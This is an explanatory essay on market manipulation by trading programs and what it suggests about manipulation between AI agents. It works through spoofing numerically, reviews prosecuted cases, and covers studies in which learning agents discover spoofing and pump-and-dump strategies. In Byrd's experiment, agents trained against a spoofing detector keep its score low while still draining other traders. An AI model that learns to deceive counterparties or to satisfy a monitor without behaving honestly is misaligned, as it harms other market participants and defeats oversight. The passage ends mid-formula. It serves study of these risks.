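# What Manipulation in Algorithmic Trading Teaches About Manipulation Between AI Agents

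## How electronic markets work and what counts as manipulation

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides which orders to send to an exchange and when to withdraw them. These programs do much of the trading in shares, futures, currencies and cryptocurrencies, and they react largely to the behaviour of other programs. For about two decades, some of them have deceived, exploited and destabilised one another. Courts, regulators and economists have documented this in unusual detail, sometimes down to individual orders.

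The record matters to anyone who runs or oversees AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out their own actions towards a goal. Agents that work for different owners have a problem in common with trading programs. Each must act on what the others show it, and the others may profit from showing it something false. Here, manipulation means acting to give others a false picture, or to move a price artificially, and profiting from their response. How this works in a market depends on what traders can see of one another.

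### The order book

What they see, on most electronic exchanges, is the limit order book, a live list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. More than half of the world's financial markets use one, according to Gould and Bonart (2015), in *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book*. Here is an invented one for a single share:

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer |
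|---|---|---|
| $10.04 | | 400 |
| $10.03 | | 300 |
| $10.02 | | 300 |
| $10.00 | 300 | |
| $9.99 | 300 | |
| $9.98 | 400 | |

The best bid, the highest price any buyer will pay, is $10.00, and the best offer is $10.02. The gap between them is the spread, and the halfway point, $10.01, is the mid price. Depth is the quantity available at or near the best prices, here 1,000 shares on each side.

A limit order specifies a price and stays open until someone trades against it or it is canceled. Someone who enters a limit order to buy 100 shares at $10.00 joins the queue behind the 300 shares already bid at that price. A market order trades immediately against the limit orders already waiting. If 300 shares are offered at $10.02 and more at $10.03, a market order to buy 400 shares takes all 300 at $10.02 and another 100 at $10.03. The buyer pays $10.0225 per share on average, and the best offer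 rises to $10.03. The less depth there is, meaning the fewer shares waiting at nearby prices, the further an order of a given size pushes the price.

The owner of a limit order can cancel it any time before it trades, usually for free. Honest traders do this all the time, especially market makers. A market maker continuously offers to buy and to sell, say at $10.00 and $10.02, and earns the two cents in between as long as the price stays put. High-frequency trading firms had taken over this job on most venues by the late 2000s, as Aldridge (2026) recounts in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*. When news makes a market maker's quotes out of date, it has to cancel them before someone faster trades against them. A cancelled order is therefore weak evidence of manipulation by itself, which is a large part of why spoofing is hard to police.

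### An order is also a message

A limit order affects other traders before it trades, and even if it never trades, because they can read it. If buyers are queueing for far more shares than sellers are offering, the price will probably rise. Algorithms reduce this to a single number, the order-book imbalance:

I = (B − A) / (B + A)

where B is the quantity buyers are displaying and A the quantity sellers are displaying. It runs from −1 (only sellers) to +1 (only buyers).

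Gould and Bonart tested how well this imbalance predicts the next price move. For ten heavily traded Nasdaq stocks over the whole of 2014, they measured the imbalance at the best bid and offer at random moments between price changes, then checked which way the mid price moved next. The imbalance predicted the direction for all ten, but more reliably for shares such as Microsoft, then priced under $50, for which the minimum price step (the "tick") of one cent is large relative to the price. For these shares, an imbalance close to 1 meant an 80 to 90% chance that the next move was upward, compared with 60 to 70% for expensive shares such as Google. When four shares are bid for every one offered, I = 0.6, and Gould and Bonart's fitted curves give a chance of about 82% for Microsoft and 59% for Google. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) reports the same dependence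 on tick size in recent cryptocurrency data.

Some programs go a step further and let the queues adjust their estimate of what the asset is worth. *RL-Exec* (2025) gives the formula for one such estimate, the micro-price:

micro-price = (offer price × shares bid + bid price × shares offered) / (shares bid + shares offered)

Only the quantities at the two best prices count toward the micro-price, which is $10.010 in the book above. One new order to buy 1,500 shares at $10.00 raises it to $10.017, even though nobody has traded.

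Gould and Bonart measured ordinary trading, in which a long queue of buyers mostly reflects people who want to buy, so their results do not establish that a fake queue would move the price too. A fake queue would do so only if other traders act on what they see. *Limit Order Strategic Placement with Adverse Selection Risk* (2016) reports that they do, starting to anticipate the next price move when the imbalance is strong and staying inactive when it is weak.

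Anyone may accept a displayed order, which keeps the display roughly honest. A trader who shows a bid for 1,500 shares has to buy 1,500 shares if enough sellers turn up. A false order therefore has a cost, which spoofers try to keep low. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) explains why spoofers rarely place false orders at the best price. An order there tilts the simple imbalance most, but any program with a large quantity to trade may fill it. Spoofers place orders deeper in the book, far enough back to be safe but near enough to influence others. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020) models the same trade-off as a calculation of expected cost and also places the likely false orders away from the top of the book.

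Fabre and Challet trained a neural network on Coinbase orders to predict how each new order changes the likely price move. Using the network, they estimated that 31% of large orders could have spoofed the market. The estimate does not show whether the traders who placed those orders intended to spoof.

### One spoofing cycle in numbers

Spoofing means misleading others about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. Given the order book in the table, a spoofer who owns 200 shares could sell them immediately at the best bid, without spoofing, for 200 × $10.00 = $2,000.

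The spoofer instead enters two large buy orders, 1,500 shares at $9.99 and 1,500 at $9.98. Displayed buying interest rises from 1,000 shares to 4,000, against 1,000 on the selling side, and the imbalance over the three price levels rises from 0 to 0.6. The risk of having to buy these shares is modest, because sellers must first fill 600 shares of other people's bids, 300 at $10.00 and 300 already queued at $9.99.

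Other programs now respond. The market maker offering 300 shares at $10.02 cancels that order to avoid selling too cheaply before a rise. A second algorithm, built to buy ahead of upward moves, bids for 200 shares at $10.02. The best bid is now $10.02 and the best offer is $10.03, so the mid price has risen from $10.01 to $10.025 although no shares have traded.

The spoofer then makes its only real trade, selling 200 shares to the new bidder for $2,004, and cancels the 3,000 shares of false bids. With the apparent demand gone, the market maker's offer returns to $10.02 and the best bid returns to $10.00.

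The spoofer makes $4 more than an honest sale would have brought. The algorithm that bought the shares loses $4 if it has to sell them straight away. It read public information in a way that is usually right, and the spoofer relied on that. The spoofer can then reverse the cycle, using false sell orders to buy the 200 shares back at $10.00. The round trip earns the spoofer $4, whereas an honest trader would have lost $4 to the spread.

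One round trip earns only $4, so spoofers make money by repeating it. A thousand round trips make $4,000. *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) describes spoofers who place false orders at several prices within milliseconds and repeat the cycle many times. Real cycles don't always go as smoothly as this example. Sometimes nobody reacts, and sometimes a big seller arrives and the spoofer ends up owning 1,500 unwanted shares.

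The manipulation also harms traders other than the direct counterparty. A genuine buyer who arrives in the middle of the cycle pays $10.03 instead of $10.02. Over time, manipulation also erodes trust in the order book. ACER, the European Union's energy regulation agency, warns in its guidance on layering and spoofing that participants who stop trusting the order book may leave the market, which weakens competition and eventually hurts energy consumers.

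### Other forms of manipulation

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2017) lists trading patterns that may indicate abuse and covers most of the terms used in enforcement. Layering is spoofing at several prices at once, as in the small example above, with false bids at $9.99 and $9.98. Momentum ignition means starting or feeding a price trend, often with real trades, so that others join it and the manipulator can exit at a better price. Quote stuffing means sending floods of orders, changes and cancellations to slow other participants down and hide one's own strategy.

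A self-match is a trade in which the same account is both buyer and seller. It adds to the reported volume even though nothing changes owners, so it can make an inactive market look active. It can also happen by accident, when two programs trading through one account fill each other's orders. The Commission's list includes a closely related practice, matched orders between colluding parties.

In a pump-and-dump, the manipulator buys an asset, drives up its price with false or exaggerated claims, and sells to the people who believed them. These claims usually spread through news, social media or chat groups, and the scheme doesn't require placing misleading orders in the order book.

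Some manipulation hardly needs a false message. The European Commission also lists "marking the close", which means trading to push an official price up or down at the moment the exchange sets it. Contracts elsewhere may pay out based on that price whether or not anyone believes it.

### Deception, exploitation and cascade

People use "manipulation" loosely for three things that call for different safeguards. Deception is creating a false impression. Exploitation is profiting from another agent's predictable behaviour, with or without deceiving it. A cascade is a chain of reactions among agents that amplifies a shock, intended or not. These can overlap, as when the spoofer above deceived an algorithm and exploited it in the same second.

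Exploitation does not require deception. When good news makes the share in the table worth $10.10, the market maker's offer of 300 shares at $10.02 remains open for a few microseconds. The fastest trader buys them and is $24 ahead, which traders call sniping. The sniper earns six times what the spoofer made, at the expense of a program whose slowness was predictable, and sends no false signal. Aldridge cites message-level data from the London Stock Exchange in which races to snipe are frequent and account for a substantial share of trading volume. Regulators do not allow all such exploitation, however. The Commission's list includes "phishing", in which a trader executes orders to uncover other people's orders and then trades on what they reveal.

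The boundary between exploitation and cascade is harder to see from prices. On 2 January 2019, Apple issued a profit warning that cited weak demand in China. According to The Conversation, the Australian dollar, which traders use as a stand-in for the Chinese economy, suddenly fell 3.5%, the yen jumped, and both had rebounded by the end of the Asian session. The news was true, and a chain of automated reactions is enough to explain the plunge. Somebody surely made money by buying near the bottom, but the episode would be exploitation only if a trader had counted on the others' reactions, for instance by selling early to set them off. Similarly, on Aldridge's reading, high-frequency traders amplified the much larger American crash of May 2010 but did not trigger it.

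Language-model trading agents could start a cascade with or without deception. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) considers agents that read the same news feed and follow nearly identical policies. If the feed carried a false story, they would all send orders in the same direction at once. In a thin book, those orders could start a cascade and resemble momentum ignition or layering, even if none of the agents were spoofing. An attacker might have planted the story in the feed to deceive the agents, or a reporter might have made an honest mistake. The orders would be identical either way, so an investigator with only the order book could easily blame the wrong party. The paper's backtest does not model how the agents' own trades affect prices, so the crash is still an inference.

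A ban on false orders would not affect the sniper or the falling Australian dollar. A trading pause might interrupt a cascade, but the $4 spoof ends long before anyone could call a pause.

### Who trades now

Several kinds of program now send orders to the same markets. The oldest follow fixed rules that a programmer wrote, such as "cancel the offer if the imbalance passes 0.5". Learning algorithms adjust their behaviour to whatever has earned most, so they can learn to manipulate a market without anyone programming them to. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) reports a simulation in which a trader trained only to maximise profit discovered spoofing, provided it could place and cancel limit orders.

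The newest trading systems are agents built on language models. They take in prices and text, keep a memory of earlier decisions, reason in words about what to do, and place trades. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) collected 185 studies on the subject and found 80 that tested a system's trading decisions in a backtest, a simulation, a benchmark or a live market. Only 47 of those 80 explicitly reported transaction costs, so together they are a weak basis for judging how such agents perform with real money.

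In May 2026 the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to dedicated trading accounts. More than 150,000 customers had opened one by 29 September, according to *Robinhood Puts the Power of Hedge Funds in Every Trader's Pocket* (Robinhood, 2026). That week the company began offering built-in agents, which run on OpenAI and Anthropic models, to its roughly 29 million customers, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). Roberts adds that eToro, Public and Coinbase also let users connect agents, and writes that agents are "transacting" on Robinhood nearly 30 million times a day. Robinhood says only that agents use its tools that often, which presumably includes looking up prices, so the figure is not a count of trades. Customers approve each of the built-in agents' trades by hand unless they switch that setting off.

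Agent accounts on Robinhood held a little over $250 million in October, less than a tenth of one percent of the nearly $400 billion on the platform, according to the earnings-call transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). So far, that is too little to move the price of a heavily traded stock. A thinly traded stock is more vulnerable, particularly if many of the agents run on the same model, and Robinhood is offering one of OpenAI's models free until the end of the year.

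## Recognising manipulation: what prosecuted cases show

The United States made spoofing a crime in its futures markets in 2010. In 2015, Michael Coscia, who ran a small firm called Panther Energy, became the first trader convicted of it by a jury. He had commissioned software to do the spoofing, so the jury could examine the plan as well as the orders.

### Large orders built to be cancelled

Coscia ran two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, for about ten weeks in 2011 on futures exchanges in Chicago and London. Cleary Gottlieb's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First-Ever Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017) sets out the sequence. If Coscia wanted to sell, the program placed a small sell order at the price he wanted. It then rapidly placed several large buy orders at prices rising towards the small order's price. Other firms' algorithms reacted to the apparent demand and filled the small order.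 The program then cancelled the large orders and ran the sequence in reverse to buy back at a lower price.

According to Midpage's case summary, *United States v. Michael Coscia*, three events could make Coscia's program cancel its large orders: some milliseconds passed, the small order filled, or a large order partly filled. The last is the most incriminating, because an honest buyer wants the order filled. If someone sold the program 5 of the 50 contracts it was bidding for, it withdrew its bid for the other 45.

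Schulte Roth & Zabel's *Spoofing Conviction Upheld* reports that other traders filled 35.61% of Coscia's small orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange but only 0.08% of his large ones. Market makers also cancel most of their orders, so the 0.08% would prove little alone. The gap between the two rates is much harder to explain innocently, because Coscia placed both kinds of order as part of the same sequence. He also accounted for 96% of all cancellations in Brent oil futures on the Intercontinental Exchange during the period. He made about $1.4 million from more than 450,000 large orders, or roughly $3 an order.

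Coscia argued that many lawful orders cancel themselves. A fill-or-kill order, for example, is cancelled unless all of it is filled immediately. Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge* reports the appeal court's answer that a trader places a fill-or-kill order hoping it will trade and cancels only if a later condition fails, while a spoofer intends to cancel from the start. Coscia's programmer had told the jury that the large orders were meant as a decoy.

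The jury had also heard that the large orders tricked rival algorithms, and that some traders left the market because of Coscia. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit held that this evidence was enough to prove fraud, and that fraud of this kind does not require a false statement. It upheld his 36-month prison sentence, and in 2021 it denied him a new trial. Coscia had already settled with regulators for a total of about $4.5 million, and he and his firm had accepted a one-year trading ban.

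### Orders that retreat, and orders placed by hand

Coscia's programs avoided unwanted trades by withdrawing their orders within milliseconds. Navinder Sarao, who traded American stock-index futures from his parents' house in London, wanted his false orders to stay on display. The 2015 complaint by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator, describes his method. His program placed four to six very large sell orders at neighbouring prices, at least three price steps above the best offer. Whenever the market moved, the program moved them all with it, so buyers almost never reached them. On 6 May 2010 it changed the orders more than 19,000 times. Algorithms that counted the whole visible book registered heavy supply throughout, and Sarao traded on the price falls that followed.

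A trader who had been studying order-book recordings tipped off the CFTC about Navinder Sarao, according to the tipster's lawyer. American prosecutors accused Sarao of spoofing and of causing the "Flash Crash" of 2010 (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Federal Spoofing Conviction*, 2017). Economists dispute his part in the crash. He pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home confinement.

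Between 2008 and 2016, JPMorgan traders in precious metals and US Treasury futures spoofed by hand, placing hundreds of thousands of false orders. These were larger than the traders' genuine orders on the other side of the market, and the traders cancelled them once the genuine orders had filled. Many of the programs they misled could react thousands of times faster than a person can click, but this speed did not protect the programs because the orders they were reacting to were false.

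JPMorgan had plenty of warning. The CFTC's 2020 order lists alerts from the bank's own surveillance system, inquiries from the exchange and the regulator, and allegations from one of its traders. JPMorgan settled that September for $920 million, and the Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution. Juries later convicted several of the traders. Three of them argued on appeal that their false orders had not misrepresented an "essential element of the bargain", because whoever bought gold from them got it at the agreed price. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The White Collar Appeal*, the same appeal court rejected this argument in August 2025 and held that spoofing is fraud.

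### False orders for 100 shares

In June 2026 Mingran Wang, a day trader in California, pleaded guilty to securities fraud involving more than 3,000 instances of spoofing. His false orders were tiny. He chose American depositary receipts (which represent shares in foreign companies) that hardly anybody traded. The complaint from the SEC (2026), the American stock-market regulator, gives the times and prices for one cycle of spoofing.

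On 23 January 2023 the best offer for receipts in Mabuchi Motor, a Japanese company, was $7.38. Wang offered to sell 100 at $7.33, which became the best offer. Four seconds later he cancelled that order and offered 100 at $7.28, then at $7.23, and so on. Within half a minute the best offer had fallen to about $7.04, although nobody had traded. Wang left one false order in place, waited 12 minutes, and bought 4,400 receipts in his wife's account at a different broker.

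He paid $6.865 to $6.87 each, which was the mid price. Assuming the best bid had not changed, the mid price before he started was about $7.03. The next day he used false buy orders to raise the best bid from $6.65 to as much as $7.00, and sold all 4,400 at $7.15 to $7.205. He made about $1,270 over the two days.

Unlike most spoofers, Wang put his false orders at the best price, but he risked at most an unwanted trade of about $700 on each. The security was so thinly traded that 100 receipts were enough to set the public quote, which set the price of his real trades. His trades made up all the volume on both days. The SEC does not identify his counterparties, but they were probably market makers whose systems priced trades from the public quote. The complaint mentions no trading program, and he could have entered orders a few seconds apart by hand.

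An earlier case followed the same pattern. The Department of Justice's *Securities Trader Pleads Guilty to Market Manipulation Conspiracy* describes Xiaosong Wang and Jiali Wang placing relatively small false orders in thinly traded securities and relatively large real orders on the other side. Anyone looking for spoofing only among large cancelled orders would miss both schemes.

Mingran Wang's scheme lasted three years. In his notes, he called hiding the "[m]ost important thing", and he planned to vary his trade sizes and holding times, switch between securities and accept some losses. When one broker began asking questions, he noted that they were about money laundering, not his trading. Investigators searched his home in July 2025 and found the notes. He agreed to forfeit more than $1.3 million and faced up to five years in prison, with sentencing set for 30 September 2026, according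 to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Parallel DOJ and SEC Spoofing Actions*.

### Real trades at the closing bell

One American case of marking the close involved no false orders. Nasdaq sets each share's official closing price in an auction at 4 p.m. Shortly before the auction, it publishes the imbalance, which is how many more shares participants want to buy than sell, or the reverse. Athena Capital Research, a high-frequency trading firm in New York, built a strategy around that announcement.

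When buyers outnumbered sellers, Athena entered an order to sell shares in the auction and bought those shares in ordinary trading. A program its staff called Gravy delayed much of that buying until the last two seconds before the auction. The burst of purchases pushed the price up, and Athena then sold at the higher price. When sellers outnumbered buyers, it did the opposite.

According to the SEC's 2014 order, Athena did this on almost every trading day for six months in 2009. In the final seconds before the close, its trades made up more than 70% of Nasdaq trading in the affected shares. Athena paid a $1 million penalty to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings.

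Athena's purchases were all real, and the firm took the risk of owning the shares. The purchases were manipulative because Athena timed them to move the closing price, which other people's trades depended on. The auction's participants had no chance to react, and whoever bought at the close paid more.

### A robot that raised its price after every trade

Two Norwegian day traders also used real trades to move a price, and were acquitted. Timber Hill, an automated trading firm, ran a robot that made markets in thinly traded shares on the Oslo stock exchange. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* names the traders as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. They independently noticed that the robot raised both its buying and selling prices whenever somebody bought shares from it, however few. Information Age reported that Larsen told a newspaper, "After acting against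 it a few times, you see how it behaves."

Norway's Supreme Court described their method in its judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012). In an example with invented numbers, the robot bids 100 kroner and offers 1,000 shares at 101, and it moves both prices by half a krone after each trade.

1. The trader buys all 1,000 shares at 101. The robot now bids 100.50 and offers at 101.50.
2. The trader buys 10 shares at 101.50, another 10 at 102, then 10 at 102.50 and 10 at 103. The robot's bid climbs to 102.50.
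3. The trader sells 1,000 shares to the robot at 102.50. The robot lowers its bid to 102, and the trader sells the last 40 there.

The trader has spent 105,090 kroner and received 106,580, a profit of 1,490. Without the four small purchases, selling the block straight back at 100.50 would have lost 500 kroner. The method needed shares that few others were trading, and it had to finish within minutes, before someone else interfered.

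Larsen and Veiby were charged with 72 such episodes between them, from November 2007 to March 2008. They grossed about 400,000 kroner, then worth roughly $75,000, though they sometimes lost money. The exchange's surveillance system raised automatic alarms several times, and on 14 March 2008 one share's price swung so much that the exchange paused trading in it. A trial court gave both men suspended prison sentences. An appeal court acquitted them, and in May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals by three votes to two.

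The conduct fell within the definition of manipulation, and both the majority and the dissenting judges agreed that the small purchases sent misleading signals about demand and created an artificial price. The majority still acquitted, with some doubt, because it thought Parliament had not meant to punish everything the wording covered. It pointed out that the men had traded openly and given no false information. They had also usually left some of the robot's shares unbought at each price, so other traders had little reason to think the share was worth more. A firm might reasonably choose a simple robot and accept occasional losses to traders who worked out how it behaved. Market professionals largely accepted the tactic, and Timber Hill eventually stopped adjusting its prices that way.

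The dissenting judges thought the men's only purpose was to profit from a price they had falsified. They argued that a human market maker who kept losing money like this would soon change tactics, but a robot continues until its owners notice, which took months in this case. They also doubted that Timber Hill was the only party affected, because the head of derivatives at a Norwegian bank had complained to the exchange several times about price swings.

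The dissent has the better argument about harm, at least for programs that nobody is watching closely. But the majority's point about information still matters, because the robot received accurate information (someone really had bought ten shares at 101.50) and responded with a bad rule. Its owner could fix the rule without knowing what the people trading against it intended.

### Bait for trading bots

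American prosecutors tried to draw the line between exploitation and deception in a case about bots that were themselves exploiting other people. On Ethereum, a blockchain used for trading cryptocurrencies, anyone can see many transactions before they take effect. Some bots look for large pending purchases, buy the same asset just before the purchase goes through, and sell just afterwards at the higher price. Traders call the profit from arranging transactions this way maximal extractable value, or MEV.

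Software called MEV-Boost gave the bots some protection. Ethereum groups transactions into blocks, and a computer called a validator adds each block to the chain. MEV-Boost hides a block's contents from the validator until the validator has signed it. By then, it should be too late for the validator's operator to rearrange the transactions for their own benefit.

In April 2023 the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno got around this. They had set up 16 validators, according to ForkLog. They sent out bait transactions that looked like purchases of rarely traded cryptocurrencies, and the bots spent about $25 million buying ahead of them. When one of the brothers' validators got its turn, it sent MEV-Boost an invalid signature, and the software revealed the block. The brothers then replaced their purchases with sales to the bots. DL News's *Court dispatch* reports that the bots ended up holding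 the illiquid coins. The switch took 12 seconds, and the bots' owners could see on the ledger exactly what had happened.

Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and money laundering. Unchained's *Mistrial Declared After MEV Brothers Accused of $25 Million Exploit* reports that prosecutors called the scheme a "bait and switch", while the defence compared it to stealing a base in baseball. A defence lawyer argued that the bait included no promise about the order of transactions. The jurors repeatedly asked for definitions of words such as "misleading". They could not agree on a verdict, and the judge declared a mistrial in November 2025. Some jurors had told him that they had cried or not slept, according to DL News. Prosecutors soon asked for a second trial.

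Blockworks argued that the jurors were right not to convict because, although the facts were clear, it was not clear that anyone had been defrauded. The defence had a reasonable point that the bait, a pending transaction, was not a guarantee. But an order on a futures exchange is not a guarantee either, because its owner may cancel it at any time, and Coscia still went to prison for placing orders he never meant to honour. A law specifically bans spoofing in futures markets, whereas the prosecutor in the brothers' case told the jury that no specific law on blockchain fraud exists.

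The invalid signature is harder to defend than the bait. MEV-Boost relied on the signature to show that the validator had committed to the block, and the brothers' signature did not commit their validator to it. The signature was false even if bots that trade ahead of other people's purchases attract little sympathy.

One way to separate exploitation from deception is to ask whether the sender was willing to be bound by the signal. Larsen and Veiby were, since they paid for each purchase that moved the robot's price. Coscia, Sarao, the JPMorgan traders and Wang were not, and they cancelled their orders. The Peraire-Buenos' bait also fails the test, since they replaced the purchases with sales before anyone could hold them to the purchases. Athena passes because it paid for its shares, but it still distorted the closing price for everyone else, so the test identifies deception but not every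 kind of manipulation.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | What moved the price or drew others in | Where the profit came from | How the false signal ended | Response the scheme relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia | Large false orders | Small trades on the other side | Cancelled after a fill or a few milliseconds | Algorithms follow the visible order book |
| Sarao | Very large false orders that moved with the price | Trades on the price falls | Cancelled | The same |
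| JPMorgan | False orders placed by hand | Smaller trades on the other side | Cancelled after the genuine order filled | The same |
| Wang | False orders for 100 shares | Much larger trades through another broker | Cancelled after seconds, the last ones after real trades | Trades priced from the public quote |
| Athena | A burst of real trades | Sales or purchases in the closing auction | No false order | The auction price follows late trading |
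| Timber Hill | Small real purchases or sales | A larger block traded back to the robot | No false order | The robot moved its prices after every trade |
| Peraire-Bueno | Bait transactions | Selling illiquid coins to the bots | Swapped for sales | Bots buy ahead of large purchases |

Cancelled orders are the best-known sign of manipulation. Coscia's programs and the JPMorgan traders both cancelled orders when an order on the other side filled, but Athena and the Norwegians cancelled nothing important. Unequal order sizes are more common, though the false or price-moving order may be either the larger or the smaller one. Nearly all the schemes depended on repetition because each cycle earned little. The exception was the Peraire-Buenos' scheme, which needed only one round because the bots would commit $25 million at once.

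In all seven cases, the manipulator relied on being able to predict the victim's response. Several of the victims' rules were sensible in ordinary conditions, and most were easy to discover by watching or making a few small trades. The owner of an AI agent can look for the same weakness before anything goes wrong by asking which signals change the agent's behaviour and how easily a stranger could produce them.

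These cases are a skewed sample, however. Investigators notice schemes that repeat a recognisable pattern, so the patterns in the table partly reflect what investigators already look for. Wang tried to avoid repeating himself, and he might never have been prosecuted if he had done so more consistently. Prosecutors in spoofing cases also prefer defendants whose intentions they can prove, and they had evidence of intent from Coscia's programmer and Wang's notes.

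People also designed the schemes in all seven cases. A learning algorithm that discovered spoofing by trial and error might place the same orders as Coscia's software, but there would be no programmer to testify that the orders were meant as decoys. It might also find a method unlike any of these, and we cannot tell from court records how often that happens.

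## Finding out whether an agent will learn to manipulate

Coscia had to explain his plan to a programmer, but a learning algorithm can find a manipulative strategy using only a score. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and comes to favour the actions that earn the most reward. A trading agent's reward is usually its profit, and a dollar made by misleading a market maker counts the same as a dollar made by forecasting well. If the agent can move prices and other traders respond predictably, training can push it towards manipulation even if its builders never intended it.

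Researchers have been testing whether this really happens for about a decade, nearly always in simulated markets.

### Early experiments

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) includes manipulation among the actions its trader can choose. The trader moves around a small grid, where each square represents a different holding of two futures contracts, and tries to reach the square with the most contracts. One square is blocked because hardly anyone is trading there. Each honest action, such as buying the first contract, has a spoofing version, and a well-placed spoof moves the blockage out of the way.

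When honest and manipulative actions cost the same, spoofing was among the best actions in most squares. From one square, a spoofer reached the goal in two steps, while an honest trader needed four. Raising the cost of manipulative actions from 1 to as much as 4.53, as a fine would, left only honest actions optimal. Making spoofing unreliable was less effective: even when a spoof shifted the blockage only one time in ten, it remained among the best actions in several squares, mostly ones where an honest order would have had the same effect.

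This shows how incentives affect a trader who already knows how to spoof, but it gives little evidence about whether a trader would discover spoofing. The program calculated the best plan from a complete description of the grid, and the researchers acknowledge that manipulation might not have been optimal on other grids.

Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, tested whether an AI trader would learn to manipulate a simulated market when manipulation was not one of the actions it could choose. At each of 800 moments, it could buy a share, sell a share or do nothing. The market also had 900 ordinary traders, who tended to buy when the price was below the share's underlying value or had recently been rising. A genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection, started with 10,000 random schedules of the AI trader's actions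 and ran each through the market. It kept the 400 most profitable, replaced or randomly altered the others, and repeated this for 1,500 generations.

Under the winning schedule, the AI trader bought heavily at the start, which pushed the price up. The trend-followers kept the price rising, and the AI trader sold at the higher prices. The search had found a pump-and-dump that used real purchases instead of false claims. Mizuta also ran the search against a fixed record of prices, which the AI trader's orders could not affect. In that setting, the AI trader simply bought shares priced below their underlying value.

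Developers usually evaluate trading programs by backtesting, or calculating what a program would have earned at historical prices. An agent cannot learn from a backtest that moving the price is profitable, because its orders never move the price. An inspector therefore cannot rely on a backtest to find out whether the agent will learn to manipulate. An agent that behaves well in a backtest may begin to manipulate if it keeps learning after its orders reach traders who react.

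Mizuta ran the search only once and tested every trading schedule in an identical market, down to the same random numbers, so the algorithm could fit its trades to events that never varied. One run is enough to show that an algorithm can discover manipulation, as Mizuta argues, but not how easily it does so.

### A learner that discovers spoofing

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) is the clearest demonstration that uses an order book. Its simulated market contained 1,000 ordinary traders with their own opinions of the share's value, and ten fast traders that predicted the next price move from the order book.

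Byrd first wrote a spoofer by hand and checked that it could profit in this market by misleading the fast traders with false bids. Byrd then used the spoofer's orders to train a recogniser, a neural network that takes 20 consecutive order messages from one trader and outputs a number Θ between 0 (honest) and 1 (spoofing). Its only inputs were whether each message placed or cancelled an order and whether the order was to buy or sell. On about half a million new sequences from the simulation, it raised 36 false alarms and missed one case of spoofing.

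The learner that replaced the handwritten spoofer chose among ordinary actions: buying immediately, bidding slightly below the market, selling its shares, cancelling its open orders, refreshing its bids or doing nothing. Its reward was the profit or loss on each sale, minus a small charge per message. After ten simulated days of training, it set off the recogniser almost as strongly as a fixed-rule spoofing strategy (0.755 against 0.842), and it profited from the same victims.

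Byrd then tried two ways of putting the recogniser into the training. One shrank the reward for a profitable sale:

new reward = reward × (1 − Θ)

A $1,000 profit at the end of a sequence with Θ = 0.9 therefore counted as only $100. The other method checked each possible action before the agent chose, and made actions that would complete a spoofing pattern less likely. These are the daily averages in simulated dollars:

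| Learner | Average Θ | Its profit | Result for each order-book trader except the fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to leave bids waiting or cancel them | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Unconstrained | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Recogniser shrinks the reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Recogniser screens the actions | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

The recogniser cut the learner's profit by about two thirds. It also eliminated the learner's rare but enormous losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when the false bids were accidentally filled.

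Byrd concludes that the guided agents avoided spoofing, but the last column gives reason to doubt this. The order-book traders still lost nearly 50 times as much to them as to the learner that could not spoof. The guided agents may have spoofed in a milder form or found another way to exploit the same traders. The recogniser cannot settle this, because training against it teaches an agent to keep Θ low, which is the same as behaving honestly only if the recogniser misses nothing. Byrd acknowledges that this kind of guidance can inhibit only the behaviour a recogniser detects.

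A manipulator's profit can also be a poor guide to the harm it causes. Multiplying the averages by the number of traders of each kind implies that the ten order-book traders together lost about $7 million a day to the unconstrained learner's spoofing. The learner kept less than 1% of that, and almost all the rest went to the 1,000 ordinary traders, who happened to be on the other side.

### A round trip that pays for itself

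Spoofing needs someone to misread an order. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, study a market in which real trades are enough, because of the way they move the price. A trade of size v, positive for a purchase and negative for a sale, permanently changes the price by

f(v) = θ sign(v)|v|^δ

and costs the trader an extra κv². The constant θ sets how strongly trades move the price. The trader makes T trades and must start and end with no holdings, so it cannot gain in expectation except through its own effect on the price.

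The opportunity arises when the exponent δ is below 1, because doubling a trade then less than doubles its effect on the price. With δ = 0.1, a trade twice as large moves the price only about 7% further. A trader can therefore buy in many small pieces, which raises the price a lot, and sell the same quantity in a few large pieces, which lowers it less.

Suppose T = 21, θ = 0.0001 and κ = 0.0003, and the trader makes 14 purchases of size a followed by 7 sales of size 2a. An average of 6.5 earlier purchases have already raised the price when it buys. When it sells, all 14 purchases have raised the price and an average of 3 earlier sales have lowered it. The expected gain is the difference between those average prices times the quantity, minus the trading costs:

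gain = 14a × [7.5 f(a) − 3 f(2a)] − 42κa² ≈ 0.0060a^1.1 − 0.0126a²

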